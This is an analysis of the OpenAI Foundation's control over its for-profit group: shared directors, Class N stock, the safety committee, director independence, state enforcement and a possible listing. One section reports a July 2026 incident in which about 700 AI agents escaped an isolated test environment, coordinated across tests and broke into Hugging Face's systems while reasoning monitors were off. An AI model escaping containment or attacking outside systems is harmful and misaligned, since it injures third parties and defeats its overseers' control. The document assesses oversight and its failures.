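There is a practical case for the Foundation and the company sharing directors. People who served only on the Foundation's board would depend on the company for information and might hear about a risky project late. Shared directors see the company's plans early. They can also bring the mission into decisions that the Foundation has no right to veto, such as which products to build. Two entirely separate boards might give the managers conflicting instructions, and a Foundation board that knew little about the business might make poor use of its power to dismiss directors.

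The arrangement works only if directors can keep two sets of duties apart. On the Foundation's board they serve the mission and the public, while on the Group's board they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. The agreements require them to take annual training on these duties. A majority of the Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides whether a director has such a relationship.

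### How the states can enforce the terms

California's charity law puts the attorney general in charge of supervising charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, so Bonta has authority over the Foundation even though it is a Delaware corporation. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has authority as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. If the Foundation's directors appointed people who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them, either attorney general could in principle go to court.

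The memorandum helps California learn of a problem in time to act. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control at the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan and charge the Foundation for their work. He has no veto, but three weeks would give him time to ask a court to stop the change.

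The Group's senior executives must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. At least once a year, the Group must publish a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's consent.

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but wrote in November 2025 that it might lead to more state oversight in practice. The attorneys general could always investigate the nonprofit, but now they also have regular meetings and can enforce specific promises. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that the concessions the state secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. Jennings told the Financial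 Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced, and sued in November over a cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out during testing in July. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants, so the state is trying to hold the nonprofit responsible as well as the company. But its heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary companies too. The suit shows that the state is willing to confront OpenAI, but it may never test the terms of the memorandum.

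### Giving up the Class N stock

The Foundation's control may not be permanent. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock, and giving it up would end some of the Foundation's rights.

| Right | Legal basis | If the Foundation gives up its Class N stock |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the Group's directors | Class N stock | Ends |
| Approving a sale, a change of mission and the other listed decisions | Class N stock | Ends |
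| Mission-only rule on safety and security | The Group's certificate of incorporation | Continues, but the Group no longer needs the Foundation's approval to change it |
| The committee's approval right | Contract with the Group | Continues, unless the unpublished contract provides otherwise |
| Free access to staff, research and models | Contract with the Group | Continues until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it |

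Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice. The Foundation's directors would have to explain how giving up power over OpenAI served the mission, and an attorney general who disagreed could sue them. If the Foundation did give up the stock, it would keep its contracts with the Group, but it would have to enforce them in court because it could no longer replace Group directors who ignored them.

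## The case that the nonprofit's control is weak

Most critics accept that the Foundation has real formal powers. They doubt it would use them against the company, because nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board and nearly all of its money is in the company's shares.

OpenAI's nonprofit board has tested its power over the company once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had full legal control at the time, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Orson Aguilar, who heads the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the nonprofit still operates "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees".

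The Class N stock gives the Foundation the same kind of power it had in 2023, and employees could resist it in the same way. Halting a model should be easier, because the Safety and Security Committee only has to withhold its approval and nobody has to accept a new boss. The 2023 episode is therefore better evidence about the power to replace directors than about the committee's veto.

### The same people on both boards

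When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaker in the coalition that fought the deal, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two bodies were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Transformer wrote that the directors "largely defer to Altman".

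Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and dismiss the Group's board is meaningless as a check and would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers to fend off a takeover by Musk.

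All but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. If replacing the Group's directors takes a simple majority of the Foundation's board, those two would need the votes of four colleagues, who would be voting to remove fellow members of the Group's board and perhaps themselves.

In July 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, which could come from the Foundation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, transferring a 5% stake would cost the Foundation about $62 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, all the owners would share the loss, and a 22% holder would lose about $14 billion. The Group's other shareholders would prefer the Foundation to pay, and the nine shared directors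 would have duties to both sides.

In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their business funds, while OpenAI took part through its charity. The grant fits the Foundation's program on jobs, so it may be proper. But it is the kind of spending Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, had in mind when she called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

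The states gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement about seven weeks early by appointing Christiano. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, under *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, argued that his tie to OpenAI would stop him from speaking honestly about AI companies. But Christiano was still publicly critical when he joined. He included OpenAI in his warning about the industry and wrote that outsiders should judge it by behavior they can verify.

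The committee is more independent than the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI named four members: Kolter, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members, including Christiano, and three of them also sit on the Group's board. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well.

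### Which directors count as independent

In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the choice to a possible listing in 2027. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as chief risk officer.

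Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the Group's nine directors:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
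- Vélez and Vince run the two banks.

The agreements require at least five of the Group's nine directors to be independent. If only Altman, the one manager on the board, fails the independence test, eight directors pass. If six directors fail, only three pass and the Group is in breach. The Group's own board decides which ties disqualify a director.

Some of these ties matter more than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software gains little if OpenAI rushes out a model, and it could suffer if the model is unsafe. A data center investor gains more directly from fast growth. The New York Stock Exchange's rules disqualify a director who works for a customer only if the customer's yearly payments exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of the customer's revenue. BNY's revenue is roughly $20 billion, so its limit would be about $400 million. Most of the nine would probably pass this test, but the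 exchange wrote it to protect shareholders, while the Foundation's directors are supposed to protect the public.

### Removal by shareholders

The Foundation can appoint and remove the Group's directors. No one else can appoint them, but according to Not For Private Gain, the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove them by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, or three of the nine current directors.

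If the Foundation votes its ordinary shares against removing a director, and those shares carry a fraction *f* of all votes, removal requires a fraction (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of the other votes.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Support needed among the other votes |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | 100% |
| 26% (at the closing) | 90% |
| 22% (roughly the current stake) | 85% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 13% | 77% |
| 10% | 74% |

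These figures assume one vote per share and a threshold based on all shares, including those whose owners don't vote.

New share sales therefore weaken the Foundation's protection only slowly. Raising $60 billion in a listing at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce a 22% stake to about 21%. The Foundation's own giving could reduce the stake more. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year to pay for grants, its stake would fall from 22% to about 13% in ten years, even if OpenAI issued no new shares.

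For now, shareholders would struggle to remove a director without Microsoft's support. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company at the closing, so if it had sided with the Foundation, the other shareholders' 47% would have fallen short of the two thirds needed for removal. If OpenAI went public, removing a director might become even harder, because many small investors never vote.

Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could remove directors who put the mission first. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so this power is more useful to shareholders as a threat. A director who expects to lose a seat for opposing a profitable product might hesitate to oppose it. The threat doesn't apply to Kolter and Christiano because they don't sit on the Group's board.

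### What caution costs the Foundation

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so caution could cost it a lot of money. If a long delay lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, a 22% stake would lose $5.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is more than five times the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in its first budget year.

Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant makes this worse, because it rewards fast growth and could bias the committee toward speed. A warrant does magnify losses, because it pays only for the part of the share price above a set price. Suppose the share price would have finished at twice the set price, but a delay makes it finish 3% lower. The Foundation's ordinary shares lose 3% of their value, and the warrant loses 6%. Still, the warrant runs until 2040, so one delay of a few months would rarely determine its value.

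A shareholder also has reasons to be careful, since a disaster caused by an OpenAI model could cost the company far more than a late launch. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the harm to everyone else could be much greater, so the share price is a poor guide to how much caution the public needs.

The mission-only rule is meant to deal with this conflict, since the Foundation is one of the stockholders whose finances the directors must ignore. But a director might let those finances influence a decision without meaning to. Taylor has argued that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more money the nonprofit will have for philanthropy, and a director who believes this could see a profitable launch as good for the mission. The rule's wording seems to exclude that reasoning, but outsiders can't check how directors reach their decisions.

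The coalition Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations collapse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Selling OpenAI shares to do this would also reduce the conflict of interest. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, but it would have fewer votes to protect them from removal.

### Staff for oversight

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The hires that the Foundation announced in March included a chief financial officer, a director of operations and people to run its grant programs. The committee's members are part-time directors. Christiano, for example, remains an adviser at the US government's center for AI standards, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI, according to the Foundation.

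The committee can borrow experts from the Group, but those experts still depend on the Group for pay and promotion, so they may be reluctant to tell the committee that their managers are wrong.

The Foundation also began looking for an executive director in March. Inside Philanthropy reported that the Foundation had not named one by mid-2026, and none of the ten items on its news page in late November announced an appointment.

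Some of the critics' best evidence is testimony that Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave at the Musk v. Altman trial in May. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer.

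The question was about research, and an overseer doesn't need its own research laboratory. The Foundation also says on its website that it controls the Group and that the committee governs safety across OpenAI. But Taylor could have mentioned the committee when he said who ensures safety, and his answer fits the Foundation's hiring.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

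OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop it. In May they noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages. On June 27, responders connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests.

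Decisions about how to test a dangerous model are safety decisions, so they fall under the mission-only rule and the committee's oversight. But the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

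This seriously weakens the case that the committee keeps OpenAI safe. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, and these agents did their damage before any release. It also has authority over development, but to use it, the members would have to know what is happening inside the company from week to week. Part-time directors without their own staff would struggle to do that.

Anthropic and Meta, which have no nonprofit parent, had similar though less serious incidents, so the lapse doesn't prove that the nonprofit's control failed. OpenAI also paused some training and testing of Astra, its next model, until the work met stricter security standards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. The pause shows OpenAI was willing to slow down after the attack, but not whether the committee asked for the pause.

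Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI's rules for its models. OpenAI had promised to review its Preparedness Framework every year, but the version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025. That version didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level, although OpenAI had already placed Astra at that level for cyberattacks. The company announced in August that it would update the framework.

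In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine the company up to $1 million each time it violates the framework. But the framework mostly covers models released outside the company, so it would do little about agents that escape during internal tests.

### Compliance with the restructuring agreements

Not For Private Gain's September report rates OpenAI on 20 terms of the agreements.

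| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N powers; published Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; directors' training; 21 days' notice |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and three independent board committees |
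| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; staff and resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director only on the Foundation's board; annual public report |

The coalition opposed the deal, yet it found no definite breach. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that outsiders can't check. The three potential breaches all concern whether the nonprofit can act independently of the company's commercial interests, but the evidence for them is uneven. The coalition doubts compliance with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but poor judgment could have caused those even if nobody put profit first. Its evidence on staffing is stronger, though it can't see what help the Group provides privately.

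A good rating doesn't always mean much either. OpenAI complies with the term on its Charter by publishing the Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it. This promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the Group's certificate of incorporation.

Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items. The other is the annual report, which the coalition expected soon after the deal's first anniversary in late October. The coalition wants OpenAI to explain which decisions count as safety and security, when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and how directors handle their two roles. The agreements require only a report that demonstrates progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply with a much less detailed one.

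The attorneys general can also act outside these 20 terms. California's lawsuit over the July attack could push OpenAI to change its testing even if nobody enforces the memorandum.

### What a stock market listing would change

Banks or large investors could press for changes to the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights before OpenAI lists its shares. The Foundation's board would have to agree to any material reduction in the Class N rights, but nine of its 11 members would also be directors of the company trying to sell the shares. The memorandum doesn't end the powers or the contractual rights when trading begins, and investors have long bought shares in companies whose founders control the vote, such as Meta and Alphabet. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both will survive a listing.

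Stock exchange rules would add little protection. US exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies where one owner holds more than half the votes for electing the board. OpenAI Group would probably be exempt, because only the Foundation can appoint directors. The agreements with the states would still require an independent majority.

Daily trading would also show investors the financial cost of caution. If the committee blocked a major model and the shares fell 10%, every investor would see the loss, but the harm the decision prevented might never be visible. However, the public would learn more about the Foundation's powers, because a company that lists its shares normally has to publish its certificate of incorporation and its most important contracts, which could include the one that gives the committee its approval right.
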